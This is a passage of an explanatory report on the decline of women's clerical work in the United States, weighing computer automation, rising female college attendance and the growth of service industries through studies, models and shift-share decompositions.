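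The study does find that unemployed routine cognitive workers became more likely, before the 2007–2009 recession, to have a professional job a year later. After the recession, they were still slightly more likely to have one than in the 1980s. On VoxEU, the researchers describe these workers, mostly women, as moving up the occupational ladder. Unemployed men from factory and construction jobs mostly switched to office, sales or service work.

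This result and the finding that women without degrees became less likely to do professional work can both be true, because they cover different people. Unemployed routine cognitive workers made up only about 1 percent of adults at any time, and they included graduates and men. By definition, they had already held an office or sales job, unlike a school-leaver who never got one. Some experienced clerks could have moved up while fewer young women without degrees got a first office job, which might have led to promotion in earlier generations.

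### Change within and between generations

If clerical work declined only because younger women did not enter it, each generation would have kept roughly the same share of clerks as it aged. In their study of local labour markets, Cortés and colleagues checked this by following six groups, defined by decade of birth from 1926–1935 to 1976–1985, from one census to the next. The census does not track individuals, but comparing a generation's jobs in 1980 and 1990 shows the net change among its members, provided that few people join or leave the group.

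They then compared the results with changes among people aged 25 to 34, who are mostly different people in each census. The table shows the additional change in women's jobs over a decade for each extra percentage point of employment that was in routine jobs at the start.

| Share of women in | Women aged 25–34, compared with women of that age a decade earlier (points) | The same generation a decade later (points) |
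|---|---|---|
| Clerical and retail work | −0.288 | −0.149 |
| Professional and technical work | +0.272 | +0.172 |
| Service work | −0.162 | −0.114 |
| No job | +0.298 | +0.117 |

In a zone where the routine share was 9 points higher, the clerical and retail share fell by 2.6 points more among young women and by 1.3 points more within a generation. Women who had already started their careers therefore also left these jobs, at about half the rate at which young women stopped entering them. The difference between young women and women already in their careers was smaller for professional work.

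The movement within generations includes women going from their late twenties to their late thirties, when many people are promoted or finish their education, so not all of it was a change of career in middle age. College completion within generations also rose more in exposed zones, by 0.16 points for each point of routine share.

These estimates do not hold education constant, so they can show women moving into professional jobs even though the national decomposition shows women without degrees moving away from them. More young women finished college in the exposed zones, and many of them probably took the new professional jobs. In the national decomposition, these women would appear in the composition effect. Together, the two studies suggest that automation helped women into professional work mostly through degrees, and did much less for women without them.

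Among young women, non-work rose as much as professional work. The loss of clerical jobs in the exposed zones therefore divided women of the same generation, with more in professional jobs and more not working. The local estimates do not show how far this division followed education, though a division by education would be consistent with the national figures.

### How much computers explain in a model economy

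The propensity could have fallen for many reasons, so Cortes and colleagues built a model to estimate how much of the change computers could have caused. It covers the four groups of women described above and five groups of men, made up of high-school dropouts of all ages and high-school graduates under 50. Between 1989 and 2014, the share of these people with jobs fell from 72.7 to 64.9 percent. Excluding the few in professional work, the share of workers in non-routine manual jobs rose from 18.4 to 30.9 percent.

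In the model by Cortes and colleagues, people choose between a routine job, a manual job and no job. Like Autor, Levy and Murnane, they assume that computers and people are interchangeable in routine work, because this gives automation the largest possible effect on routine jobs. More computers therefore push down the routine wage. The workers who are worst at routine work then switch to manual jobs, and some people stop working because work now pays less on average.

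In 2014, the stock of computers, software and communications equipment was about 2.7 times as large as it would have been with steady growth since 1989. The researchers used this difference as their measure of the change in technology in several versions of the model.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone is equally good at routine and manual work. The manual share of jobs rises only about a ninth as much as it actually did, to 19.8 percent, but the employed share falls about two-thirds as much as it actually did, to 67.4 percent. To reproduce the whole shift into manual jobs, the increase in computer capital would have to be about six times larger in logarithms, which would put the stock at roughly 400 times its trend level.

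Automation explains more if workers differ in their ability at routine work. It can then account for up to about half of the shift to manual jobs, but when it does, it accounts for less than a third of the fall in employment. Even this requires the extreme assumptions that routine pay drops steeply as computers arrive and that manual pay hardly changes as more workers move into manual jobs.

The model cannot easily explain both the move into manual jobs and the move out of work. Workers take manual jobs in large numbers only if pay there holds up, but if it does, working remains worthwhile and few people stop. When Cortes and colleagues made people's decision to work more sensitive to pay, the model explained about half of each change. When they doubled the increase in the logarithm of computer capital, which raised it to about 7.4 times its trend level, the model came close to matching both.

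Cortes and colleagues attribute this limited contribution to automation in their 2016 working paper, but to "this standard model" in the abstract of the 2017 journal version. The second wording is safer, since the contribution may look small because of what the model leaves out.

The model leaves out much that matters for women's clerical work. It pools women with men, although the men mostly lost factory jobs, and assumes that both respond to pay in the same way. It does not allow anyone to enter professional work or take a degree. It also counts only computer growth above the trend, although ordinary growth in office computing could have replaced clerks too. The estimate of "at most half" is therefore not an upper limit on automation's role in women's move out of clerical work, but it does show that a large fall in routine employment does not by itself prove that computers caused it.

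### Why other models give different answers

Cortes and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from those of vom Lehn (2015), in *Labor Market Polarization, the Decline of Routine Work, and Technological Change*. The first is that vom Lehn lets workers' skills change over time, which also changes how willing people are to do each kind of work, while Cortes and colleagues hold abilities and preferences fixed. If rising skills make it easier to leave routine work, the same fall in the price of machines can move more people out of it.

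The second reason is that the models consider technological changes of different sizes. Vom Lehn models the whole path of improvement in equipment, with businesses deciding how much to buy as it improves. Cortes and colleagues use only the departure of computer capital from its trend. An economist who believes that decades of steadily cheaper machines reduced clerical work should prefer the first approach, because the second treats most of that process as normal growth.

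Allowing for more technology still leaves some difficulties. In the 2020 journal version of the same work, vom Lehn found that the standard account gets the timing wrong. Employment shifted from middle-skilled jobs to high- and low-skilled ones quickly before 2000 and more slowly afterwards. If employers always responded to cheaper machines to about the same degree, the changes in machine prices would not have produced this pattern.

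That objection may apply less to office work than to routine jobs in general. The share of the American population in routine cognitive work fell by 1.4 percentage points between 1989 and 1999 and by 1.3 points in the following decade, so there was little slowdown to explain. A model fitted to clerical work alone might therefore attribute more of the decline to computers than one fitted to factory work as well.

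## Women's education as a cause and as a response

The model that Cortes and colleagues built does not allow for people getting degrees because office jobs are disappearing, though many American women may have done so. If they did, part of the effect of computers appears in the statistics as an effect of education.

### How far women's education rose

In 1960, 38 percent of American women who had just finished high school were in college that October, compared with 54 percent of men, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, or NCES (2024). The two rates were close from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, and women's has been higher in every year since 1988 except 1995. *Gender Inequalities in the Transition to College* reports that women earned 35 percent of bachelor's degrees in 1960, reached parity with men in 1982, and earned 58 percent by 2003.

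The table shows enrolment and degrees around the years of the IMF comparison. The enrolment figures are for 1994, 2016 and 2023. The degree figures come from another NCES (2024) table and are for 1995, 2016 and 2024.

| Percentage of | Mid-1990s | 2016 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women starting college soon after high school | 63.2 | 71.9 | 65.3 |
| Men starting college soon after high school | 60.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
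| Women starting at a four-year college | 44.1 | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Women aged 25–29 with at least a two-year degree (estimate) | 34 | 50 | 57 |
| Men aged 25–29 with at least a two-year degree | 32 | 42 | 45 |
| Everyone aged 25–29 with at least a bachelor's degree | 24.7 | 36.1 | 40.2 |

The estimates for women's degrees come from comparing the figures for men with those for everyone, assuming the age group has equal numbers of men and women. In 2024, 40.1 percent of women and 37.1 percent of men aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree (Census Bureau, 2025).

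Enrolment estimates for a single year have a large sampling error, nearly 5 percentage points either way for women in 2016. Women's enrolment rate has fallen since then, mostly at two-year colleges, which enrolled 22 percent of women leaving high school in 2016 and 17 percent in 2023.

Most of the growth in women's enrolment came before 1994, when the IMF comparison begins. The rate rose by 25 points between 1960 and 1994 and by about 9 points between 1994 and 2016. But the education of the workforce changes later than enrolment. Women who left school in the 1950s were still at work in 1994, and by 2016 much better-educated generations had replaced them.

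### How more graduates change the mix of jobs

Women with degrees are less likely than other women to become clerks and more likely to become professionals. As a larger share of women get degrees, the share in clerical jobs therefore falls and the share in professional jobs rises, even if workplace technology doesn't change. This is the composition effect described in the previous section.

The degree figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the clerical decline education could explain. By the same method as in the table, the share of women aged 25 to 29 with at least a two-year degree rose by about 13 points between 2000 and 2019, from 40 to 53 percent. Over those years, administrative support fell from about 22 to 16 percent of employed prime-age women in the New York Fed figures. Education's contribution can be estimated by multiplying the rise in degrees by the difference in the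 likelihood of doing clerical work between women with and without degrees. If women without degrees were 15 points more likely to do it, for example, education would account for about 2 points of the 6-point decline.

The gap in clerical work between women with and without degrees also has an upper limit. If no woman with a degree had done clerical work in 2000, about 37 percent of those without degrees would have had to do it to produce the overall share of 22 percent. Even with a gap that large, rising education would account for only 4.8 percentage points of the fall. This estimate is approximate because it uses young women's education as a stand-in for that of all women under 55, but it suggests that rising education alone cannot explain the decline.

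Going to college did not reliably take women out of routine jobs. Chuan and Zhang used census data to study workers aged 18 to 30 between 1970 and 2000. The share of women who lacked college experience and worked in the most routine third of occupations fell from 31.8 to 14.1 percent, apparently of all young working women. The share who had college experience and worked in those same occupations rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, offsetting more than half of that fall.

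The composition calculation also assumes that employers create enough professional jobs for the extra graduates. If they do not, some graduates take office jobs that would once have gone to women without degrees. Better education for some women then reduces other women's chances of getting office jobs, which a decomposition counts as a propensity effect. The American figures are consistent with this, since professional work's share rose by little more than half as much as changes in age and education alone would have produced. Education still explains the growth of professional work much better than the decline of clerical work.

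### College as a response to disappearing office jobs

For most American women without a college degree, the alternatives to office work paid poorly. In 2000, according to Chuan and Zhang, non-college jobs dominated by women, such as cashier, housekeeper and cosmetologist, had median pay below the 20th percentile of earnings. Median pay for miners, machinists and truck drivers, nearly all of them men, was between the 40th and 80th percentiles. When office jobs for high-school graduates disappeared, women therefore gave up less pay by going to college, while many men could still get well-paid jobs without a degree.

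Chuan and Zhang tested this across the 722 commuting zones, using censuses from 1960 to 2000. They defined routinization as the fall since 1950 in the share of a zone's non-college workers employed in the most routine third of occupations. They asked whether more high-school graduates aged 18 to 25 had enrolled in college where routinization was greater.

The study measured routinization among workers aged 25 and over to guard against reverse causation. If young women went to college for some unrelated reason, fewer of them would be available for office jobs, and the local share of routine work would fall.

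Older workers' jobs could still reflect local attitudes or schools, so Chuan and Zhang also used an instrument:

predicted administrative share = Σ (industry's share of the zone's workers in 1950) × (share of that industry's workers, nationally, in administrative occupations in a given year)

An occupation counts as administrative if its job advertisements, taken from the newspaper advertisements that Atalay and colleagues collected, often contain the words "administrative", "paperwork", "filing" or "typing". This instrument changes from census to census as the work in each occupation changes, whereas the one in the study by Cortés and colleagues uses only 1950 data.

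Each extra point of predicted administrative share was associated with 0.387 points more routinization and 0.224 points more enrolment among young women. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.58, so each point of routinization raised women's enrolment by about 0.6 points (95 percent interval about 0.26 to 0.90). Zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of routinization were 5.5 points apart, which implies a gap of just over 3 points in women's enrolment.

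The main reason for doubt is the instrument. Chuan and Zhang argue that zones with many administrative industries in 1950 had the most routine office work to lose. But their equations remove all lasting differences between zones, so the estimates depend on how the predicted administrative share changed over time. That argument gives no reason to expect routine work to have declined more where the predicted share grew faster.

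Other evidence supports their interpretation. Zones with more administrative industries in 1950 bought more office computers per worker in the 1980s. The estimate for women stays between 0.37 and 0.78 across eight alternative versions. One leaves out New York and Boston, where the newspapers were based. Several others use different instruments, including one built from routine work in general, although these instruments share the same basic design. The margins of error account for the links between zones with similar industries that Adão, Kolesár and Morales identified.

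Routinization could also have raised enrolment by making college graduates' jobs more attractive rather than by removing other jobs. When Chuan and Zhang controlled for pay in occupations with a lot of abstract work, their estimate changed only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61. This suggests that the loss of jobs for high-school graduates had its own effect on enrolment.

For men, the estimate is 0.44, with an interval from just below zero to 0.90. The effect on men is uncertain, but not clearly smaller than the effect on women. Men may have responded similarly to losing routine jobs but had fewer of them to lose. Around 70 percent of non-college women held such jobs over the period, compared with 40 percent of non-college men. In a summary of the published version, *Data and Code* (2025), Chuan and Zhang describe men's enrolment as "largely unaffected", a stronger claim than their 2023 estimates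 support.

### The model behind the 44 percent

The regressions compare places, so they do not show how much of the national rise in women's enrolment came from routinization. To estimate that, Chuan and Zhang built a Roy model, in which people choose the work that suits their mix of skills. They fitted it to data on 8,540 Americans from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed the same people since 1979.

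Each person in the model makes two decisions. She first chooses whether to go to college, and then whether to stay at home or take a white-collar, blue-collar or pink-collar job. White-collar occupations are those in which most workers have been to college. Blue-collar and pink-collar occupations are those dominated by male and female high-school graduates respectively. She goes to college if

expected value of her best option with college − cost of college > expected value of her best option without college

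The value of an occupation to a woman includes pay and other benefits, and depends on her skills and on how far routinization has gone in her commuting zone. College requires effort as well as money, and how much it requires varies with her ability and family background.

Chuan and Zhang used military aptitude tests to estimate cognitive skill, mainly from reading and mathematics; mechanical skill, from questions on cars, electronics and machinery; and administrative skill, from speed tests in coding and arithmetic. Men had more mechanical skill on average and women more administrative skill. Men with strong mechanical skills were less likely to go to college, because blue-collar work paid them well. Strong administrative skills led women into pink-collar jobs, but those jobs paid less, so the skills did not discourage women from going to college.

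They then changed routinization from its 1980 level to its 2000 level and kept everything else the same.

| Share of people who | Women, with 1980 routinization (%) | Women, with 2000 routinization (%) | Change for women (points) | Change for men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to college | 61.1 | 65.0 | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| Do white-collar work | 40.4 | 61.0 | +20.6 | +4.2 |
| Do pink-collar work | 34.8 | 15.3 | −19.5 | +0.2 |
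| Do blue-collar work | 3.8 | 4.9 | +1.1 | −3.2 |
| Have no job | 20.9 | 18.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 |

Women's enrolment grew by 9 points between 1980 and 2000, and the simulated increase of 4.0 points is 44 percent of that growth. For men, the simulated increase of 1.6 points is about 80 percent of the growth, but only because their enrolment grew by just 2 points. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which sex responded more.

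The 44 percent depends heavily on the model. In the model, a point of routinization raises women's enrolment by 1.03 points on average, compared with 0.58 in the regressions. Chuan and Zhang explain the gap by noting that women's responses vary widely, which a single regression estimate does not capture well. If the regression estimate applied to every woman, the same routinization would account for about 2.3 points, or a quarter of the growth. In a 2021 draft, Chuan and Zhang put the figure much higher, at 67 percent for women and 31 percent for men.

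The simulated change in jobs is harder to believe than the change in enrolment. In the simulation, almost all women who leave pink-collar work move into white-collar work. In the census, office jobs fell by 15 percentage points as a share of young women's employment between 1970 and 2000, while service and sales jobs rose by 12 points and management and business jobs by less than 6. Some of those young women were students with part-time jobs, but the difference between the simulation and the census is large. Routinization also slightly reduces the share of women without jobs in the simulation, whereas Cortés and colleagues found that this share rose more in places more exposed to routinization.

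Even in the model, extra college enrolment explains little of the change in women's jobs. White-collar work grows by 20.6 points and enrolment by 4.0. If every additional student moved from pink-collar to white-collar work, they would account for about a fifth of the shift. The rest comes from women who made the same decision about college, including many who would have enrolled anyway but taken a pink-collar job after college.

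Some women also enroll in college without graduating. In the American decomposition, women with some college but no degree became less likely to do professional work. Routinization could therefore have led many more women to enroll without giving all of them a better chance of a professional career.

### Completed degrees in more routine places

Cortés and colleagues measured completed degrees, which better indicate who could enter professional work. They looked at people aged 25 to 34, who were young enough to have changed their education in response to the previous decade's job losses.

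In 1980, men in this age group were about 5 points more likely than women to have a degree. The gap then moved in women's favour by an average of about 2.8 points a decade. Cortés and colleagues estimate that this shift was about 0.7 points a decade larger in a zone at the 80th percentile of routine employment in 1980 than in one at the 20th.

Like the segregation estimate, this one measures a gap between two zones, so it does not mean that automation caused a quarter of the national swing.

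The placebo test for 1950 to 1980 supports automation as the cause, because the college gap did not clearly change more in zones with more routine work than in other zones. This result is more reassuring than the one for occupational segregation.

Changes in pay would also have encouraged women to graduate. Between 1980 and 2017, the wage advantage of female college graduates over women with only a high-school diploma grew by an average of 32 percentage points, and the increase was about 10 points larger in the more routine of the two zones than in the other. For men, the increase was about 8 points larger, and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Young people in exposed places thus had more to gain from a degree and fewer jobs available without one. However, the ability of the average graduate may have changed as more people went to college, so the wage figures do not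 measure the value of a degree exactly.

Some of the 0.7 points may reflect graduates moving to cities with a lot of routine work, rather than more women choosing to graduate. The estimates are much larger when Cortés and colleagues include people born in other states or abroad, which suggests that educated women moved to these cities. The main sample excludes these migrants, but it still counts a woman who grew up in a small Texas town, graduated and moved to Dallas as a Dallas graduate.

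### Other reasons for women's lead in college

Automation cannot be the only reason women overtook men, because women's college enrolment was rising quickly in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. Another possible reason is that girls became better prepared for college. In *The homecoming of American college women* (2006), Goldin, Katz and Kuziemko compared people who finished high school in 1957, 1972 and 1992. Between 1972 and 1992, girls narrowed the gap with boys in mathematics and science courses and in test scores.

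But better preparation is partly a response to girls' job prospects. A girl who expects to need a degree has a reason to take more mathematics, whether because professions are opening to women or because office jobs are disappearing. Controlling for high-school courses could therefore hide part of automation's effect.

Girls also get better marks than boys. Cortés and colleagues cite a review by O'Dea and colleagues of 227 studies covering more than 1.6 million pupils, which found that girls' grades were 6.3 percent higher and varied 10.9 percent less. Unless this advantage grew, it cannot by itself explain why women went from trailing men in education to leading them. But it could have had little effect while obstacles kept women out of college, and more effect once those obstacles weakened.

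Cortés and colleagues cite a related 2010 argument by Gary Becker, William Hubbard and Kevin Murphy that the non-monetary costs of college, such as the effort of studying, are lower on average for women than for men and vary less. If most women face similar costs, many are close to the point where college becomes worth it. A rise in the value of a degree then leads more women than men to enrol, even if the value rises equally for both. This complements the automation account, since cheaper computers are one reason the value of a degree rose.

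Changes in the careers women expected may also have raised their enrolment. A woman who plans to work for forty years gains more from a degree than one who expects to stop when she marries. In Chuan and Zhang's model, if women had been as likely as men to work in 1980, their enrolment would have been 1.9 points higher, less than half the 4.0 points from routinization. Pink-collar work would have grown by 7.4 points, because many of the extra workers would have taken those jobs. The simulation changes only whether women work, so it leaves out the opening of careers such as law and medicine, which may have mattered more to a student than the length of her working life.

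A degree can also improve a woman's prospects in marriage, such as her chance of marrying a man with a high income. Ge (2011), in *Women's College Decisions*, estimated a model of college, work and marriage with data from the same youth survey. Without any benefits from marriage, the predicted share of women enrolling falls from 58.0 to 50.5 percent. This difference is the estimated contribution of marriage to the level of enrolment in one generation. Marriage could explain the increase between generations only if its benefits had grown.

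The 7.5 points from marriage and the 4.0 points from routinization are therefore estimates of different things. In their study of completed degrees, Cortés and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by controlling for local differences in marriage rates and household income between women with and without degrees.

### Holding education fixed or letting it respond

Suppose that the share of women who go to college rises from 40 to 50 percent over twenty years. Among women who do not go, computers reduce the share who work as clerks from 40 to 30 percent, and nothing else affects that share. Throughout the period, 10 percent of women who went to college are clerks and 60 percent work in professional jobs, as do 10 percent of women who did not go.

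Suppose also that automation caused 44 percent of the rise in college attendance, as in Chuan and Zhang's model. Without automation, 45.6 women would have gone to college instead of 50. The last two columns of the table show two scenarios without automation.

| Of every 100 women | At first | Twenty years later | Later, without automation but with the same education | Later, without automation or the education it caused |
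|---|---|---|---|---|
| In college | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45.6 |
| Clerks | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26.3 |
| Professionals | 30 | 35 | 35 | 32.8 |

The number of clerks falls by 8, to 20. If education is held fixed, there would have been 25 clerks without automation, so automation accounts for 5 of the 8, or 63 percent. If education can respond, there would have been 26.3 clerks without automation, so it accounts for 6.3 of the 8, or 79 percent.

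Whether education is held fixed matters far more for professional work. If it is held fixed, automation explains none of the increase of 5, because women with the same education have the same chance of a professional job as before. If education can respond, automation explains 2.2 of the 5, or 44 percent.

The first set of figures measures how computers changed the jobs of women with a given education. The propensity effect in the American decomposition is closest to this. The second set estimates how women's jobs would have differed if computers had never become cheap, which is what we mean by automation causing the move. The local estimates by Cortés and colleagues are closer to the second kind, because they let education change along with jobs.

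Changing the 44 percent affects the estimate for professional growth much more than the estimate for the clerical decline. If automation caused only a quarter of the rise in college attendance, as the regression estimate implies, it would account for 72 percent of the clerical decline and 25 percent of the professional growth. If it caused 67 percent of the rise, as in the 2021 draft, it would account for 88 and 67 percent, respectively. An estimate of automation's role in women's move into professional work therefore depends mostly on why women went to college, and the evidence on that is far from settled.

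## Growing demand for health, education and professional services

A degree in nursing or accountancy leads to a professional job only if employers need more nurses or accountants, and in rich countries they did. Services' share of all working hours grew by an average of 0.64 percentage points a year in 17 countries between about 1970 and 2005, according to Olivetti and Petrongolo's *The Evolution of Gender Gaps in Industrialized Countries* (2016). Health care and business services were among the fastest-growing industries. This growth would have changed women's work somewhat even without cheap office computers.

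### Why employment moves to services

As people grow richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on services. A family whose income doubles may well want more schooling, medical treatment and financial advice, but it rarely buys twice as many fridges.

Slow productivity growth in services has a similar effect. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, 50 might make one unit of goods each and 50 might provide one unit of care each. If output per factory worker doubles, output per carer stays the same, and people still want equal amounts of goods and care, 33 workers will make about 67 units of goods and the other 67 will provide 67 units of care. Employment in care grows by a third, even though people's need and preference for care have not changed. This result depends on goods and care being poor substitutes. If they were close substitutes, people would buy more goods in place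 of care as goods became relatively cheaper, and workers would move into goods production instead.

Ageing also raises demand for health care, which can help explain the growth of nursing, but not that of teaching or accountancy.

Services also grow when families start to pay for work they once did themselves, a shift economists call marketization. A woman who takes an office job and pays a nursery to look after her son adds her own job and part of a nursery worker's to the employment statistics, even though someone was already looking after the boy. Olivetti and Petrongolo say marketization probably played no part in the growth of business services, since few families had done work such as auditing for themselves. They also report that service sectors tend to be smaller in countries with heavier taxes on second earners and larger in those with public child care. Policy may therefore affect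 how quickly paid services replace housework, though these are only correlations.

### Jobs lost between industries and within them

Growing demand for services changes the mix of industries, whereas new office software changes the mix of jobs inside each industry. A shift-share decomposition separates the two. For women's clerical work, it is

change in clerical share = Σ c̄ × Δs + Σ s̄ × Δc

where s is the share of employed women who work in an industry, c is the proportion of those women who are clerks, Δ is the change between two dates, and a bar marks the average of the two dates. The part with Δs is the between-industry component and the part with Δc is the within-industry component. Because the formula uses averages, it has no interaction term, unlike the earlier decomposition by age and education.

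In this invented example, 100 women work in either factories or hospitals.

| Industry | Women, at first | Clerks, at first | Women, later | Clerks, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 40 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Hospitals | 60 | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 100 | 14 |

Clerks make up 30 percent of the women in factories at both dates, but their share of the women in hospitals falls from 20 to 10 percent. The between-industry component is 30 percent of −20 plus 15 percent of +20, or −3 points. The within-industry component is −7 points and comes entirely from hospitals, where an average of 70 women work and the clerical share falls by 10 points.

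The factories lost six clerks because they needed fewer people of every kind. An explanation for that decline would have to start with imports, factory machinery or changes in what people buy. The hospitals took on 20 more women but ended up with four fewer clerks, so weak demand for hospital care cannot explain the loss of clerks. The hospitals must have changed how they handle paperwork or who does it. They may have bought software, sent the billing abroad or made nurses type their own notes.

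However, a within-industry fall does not prove that automation was the cause. If the hospitals had kept all 12 clerks and hired 20 nurses, the clerical proportion would still have dropped from 20 to 15 percent. Automation can also contribute to a between-industry fall, because machines that replace factory workers reduce the factories' share of employment. Outsourcing makes the two kinds of change even harder to separate. A bookkeeper whose employer hands its accounts to an outside firm may move from manufacturing to business services while doing the same job.

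Between 2000 and 2019, the share of employed American women aged 25 to 54 who worked in administrative support fell from 22 to 16 percent. Growth in other jobs accounts for about one point of that fall. The New York Fed figures imply that the total number of employed women in this age group rose from roughly 45 million to 47 million. If the number in administrative support had stayed at 10 million, their share would have fallen only to about 21 percent.

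Growing demand for services explains where women found work after 2000 much better than it explains why offices employed fewer of them. If expanding hospitals and schools had drawn women out of offices, employers should have been short of clerks, and unemployed office workers should have found new office jobs easily. But after 2009 their chance of finding one was about half what it had been in the 1980s.

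### Services and women's hours and pay

Ngai and Petrongolo (2017), in *Gender Gaps and the Rise of the Service Economy*, studied how far the growth of services narrowed the gaps in paid hours and hourly pay between American women and men. Between 1968 and 2008, women's paid hours rose from 37 to 73 percent of men's, and their hourly pay rose from 62 to 81 percent of men's. All of the net increase in women's hours was in services, while all of the net fall in men's was in manufacturing, construction and other goods production. Over the same period, the time women spent on housework and child care fell from about 41 to 31 hours a week. These figures come from *How the rise of the service sector boosted the demand for women* (2017), a summary that Ngai and Petrongolo wrote for the LSE Business Review website.

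In an earlier draft of the study, released in 2014, Ngai and Petrongolo used a shift-share decomposition to examine the rise in women's share of all paid hours from 29.9 percent in 1968 to 45.3 percent in 2009. Just over a third of the rise came from the growth of services, whether they divided the economy into two industries or seventeen. The rest came from women's growing share of hours within industries. Post and telecommunications was the only industry where women's share of hours fell, because telephone operators, 98 percent of whom were women, had almost disappeared.

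Women's pay rose along with their hours, which again suggests stronger demand for their work. But falling discrimination could also have raised both, so rising pay does not show that the growth of services was responsible.

To estimate how much services contributed, Ngai and Petrongolo built a model with three sectors: goods, paid services and unpaid services at home. Two expressions determine how strongly work moves between them:

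move from goods to services = (1 − ε) × (productivity growth in goods − productivity growth in paid services)

move from home to paid services = (σ − 1) × (productivity growth in paid services − productivity growth at home)

ε measures how readily people swap goods for services, and σ how readily they swap home services for paid ones. In the example of goods and care, ε was zero because people insisted on fixed proportions. If ε were 1, uneven productivity growth would not move workers between goods and services. If σ is 2 and productivity grows by 1 percent a year in paid services and 0.5 percent at home, hours in paid services grow by 0.5 percent a year relative to hours of housework.

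Neither expression refers to women. The link to women's work comes from the assumption that women have a comparative advantage in services, which depend less on physical strength and more on communication. Growth in services then raises demand for women's work relative to men's. In support, Ngai and Petrongolo note that in 1968 the average working woman spent three-quarters of her paid hours in services, while the average working man spent half. But women may have worked in services partly because other employers would not hire them, so some of this apparent advantage could reflect exclusion.

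The model accounts for all of the growth in services' share of hours between 1970 and 2006. It also accounts for a third of the rise in women's paid hours and a fifth of the narrowing of the pay gap, but only 9 percent of the fall in men's hours. In the 2014 draft, it accounted for nearly half of the rise in women's hours, so the estimate is sensitive to how the model is set up. The estimate also covers only how much women worked and does not distinguish between their occupations, so a clerk in an insurance office and a nurse in a hospital both count as women in services.

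Services played a larger role in other countries, according to the same kind of decomposition. Olivetti and Petrongolo divided each of 17 economies into 12 industries and found that women's share of working hours rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Changes in the mix of industries accounted for 3.9 points, or 52 percent, of that rise, with health and business services contributing most. In Britain, Germany, France and the Scandinavian countries, changes in industry mix accounted for at least the whole rise.

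The industry mix also helps explain differences between countries. In the 1980s, women's share of hours in the United States was 3.3 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere, and 2.6 points of that gap came from its larger service industries. By the 2000s the gap had narrowed to 2 points, mainly because women's share of hours within industries had risen in other countries. *Gender gaps across countries and skills* attributes about a third of the international variation in gender gaps in pay and hours to industry structure.

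Olivetti and Petrongolo also found that the mix of occupations within goods and services had barely shifted in women's favour in any of five countries, including the United States and Britain. In Britain it had shifted slightly against them. A decline in office work inside growing industries would have shifted the mix against women, but five broad groups of occupations are too few to isolate this effect. They add that cause and effect are hard to establish. Growth in services may have drawn women into paid work, but if women prefer service jobs, their entry into paid work could also have made services grow.

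### A shrinking middle before the computer

Economists attribute job polarization, the growth of well-paid and badly paid occupations relative to those in the middle, to computers. If changes in industry also reshaped occupations, some of this polarization should predate computers. Bárány and Siegel (2017), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, looked for earlier polarization in American census data from 1950 to 2000 and a large survey from 2007. They ranked 183 occupations by average hourly pay in 1980 and followed each one's pay and share of working hours over periods of 30 years.

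Middle-paid occupations had the weakest pay growth in every period, including 1950–1980, and most clearly in the earliest periods. The same pattern in employment was strongest after 1980 but seemed to be present before. It is clear in the 1960s, though it does not hold in every decade.

Bárány and Siegel then split the change in each occupation's share of hours worked from 1960 to 2007 into between-industry and within-industry components. The size of each component depends on how finely they divided jobs and industries, so the table gives the between-industry component at both levels of detail.

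| Type of work | Change in share of hours (points) | Between industries, 3 broad industries | Between industries, 11 industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | +5.7 | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| Routine | −19.1 | −6.3 | −10.0 |
| Abstract | +13.5 | +3.2 | +5.6 |

Changes in the mix of industries account for more than half of the growth in manual work, between a third and a half of the fall in routine work, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the growth in abstract work, which includes professional and managerial jobs. Most of the growth in abstract work therefore happened within industries.

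Bárány and Siegel also built a model in which productivity grows fastest in manufacturing and workers choose the industry that pays them best. Hospitals, banks and shops then have to raise pay to attract people out of factories. Depending on the assumptions, the model reproduces 62 to 99 percent of the movement of workers between industries and 33 to 59 percent of the pay gains in services relative to manufacturing. It does not specify why productivity grew faster in factories. Bárány and Siegel accept that computers may have been part of the reason since the 1980s, but computers can hardly explain the faster growth in earlier decades.

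These results combine women and men, and "routine" covers factory workers as well as clerks. Manufacturing, defined here to include mining and construction, accounted for about half of routine employment between 1950 and 2007, so routine jobs disappeared as it shrank. But office work's share of American employment kept growing until about 1980, partly because banks, insurers and government departments needed so many clerks. Clerical work did not start to shrink before computers, although the middle of the job market as a whole may have. The shift towards services had been creating office jobs for decades, so it cannot easily explain why they began to disappear in the 1980s, unless something had changed inside the offices.

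### Educated women and work once done at home

Cerina, Moro and Rendall (2021), in *The Role of Gender in Employment Polarization*, dispute even the early start because they find no polarization of employment between 1960 and 1980. Women's employment grew fairly evenly across low-paid and high-paid occupations, while men's shifted steadily towards better-paid ones. Their periods and methods differ from those of Bárány and Siegel, whose own decade-by-decade results are uneven, so the case for polarization before computers is stronger for pay than for employment.

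Cerina and colleagues measured how each occupation's share of total hours worked changed from 1980 to 2017, and split the change between women and men. Women accounted for most of the growth in the best-paid occupations and essentially all of it in the very worst-paid. Growth in the worst-paid occupations came from services that families can also provide for themselves, such as child care, cleaning and meals, while growth in the best-paid came from the rest of the economy.

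They think the two ends are connected. As graduates' pay rose, educated women spent more time in paid work and less on housework, and their families bought replacements for the work they had stopped doing. American data on how people use their time broadly fit this account:

| Change in weekly hours | Married women with a degree | Married women without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, 1980–2017 | +8.8 | +6.2 |
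| Woman's work at home, 1975–2017 | −8.3 | −6.3 |
| Husband's work at home, 1975–2017 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Couple's total work at home, 1975–2017 | −3.9 | −1.6 |

Between 1980 and 2003, the share of spending on replacements for housework rose by 1.8 percentage points among married women with degrees and 1.1 points among those without. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

Cerina and colleagues tested the idea in a model by imposing a 36 percent tax on educated women's pay in 2017, roughly enough to cancel that group's gains since 1980. Employment then grew much less at both ends. The same tax on educated men, or on women or men without degrees, did not reduce growth at both ends. In this model, women who become lawyers instead of secretaries therefore also help create jobs in services such as childminding.

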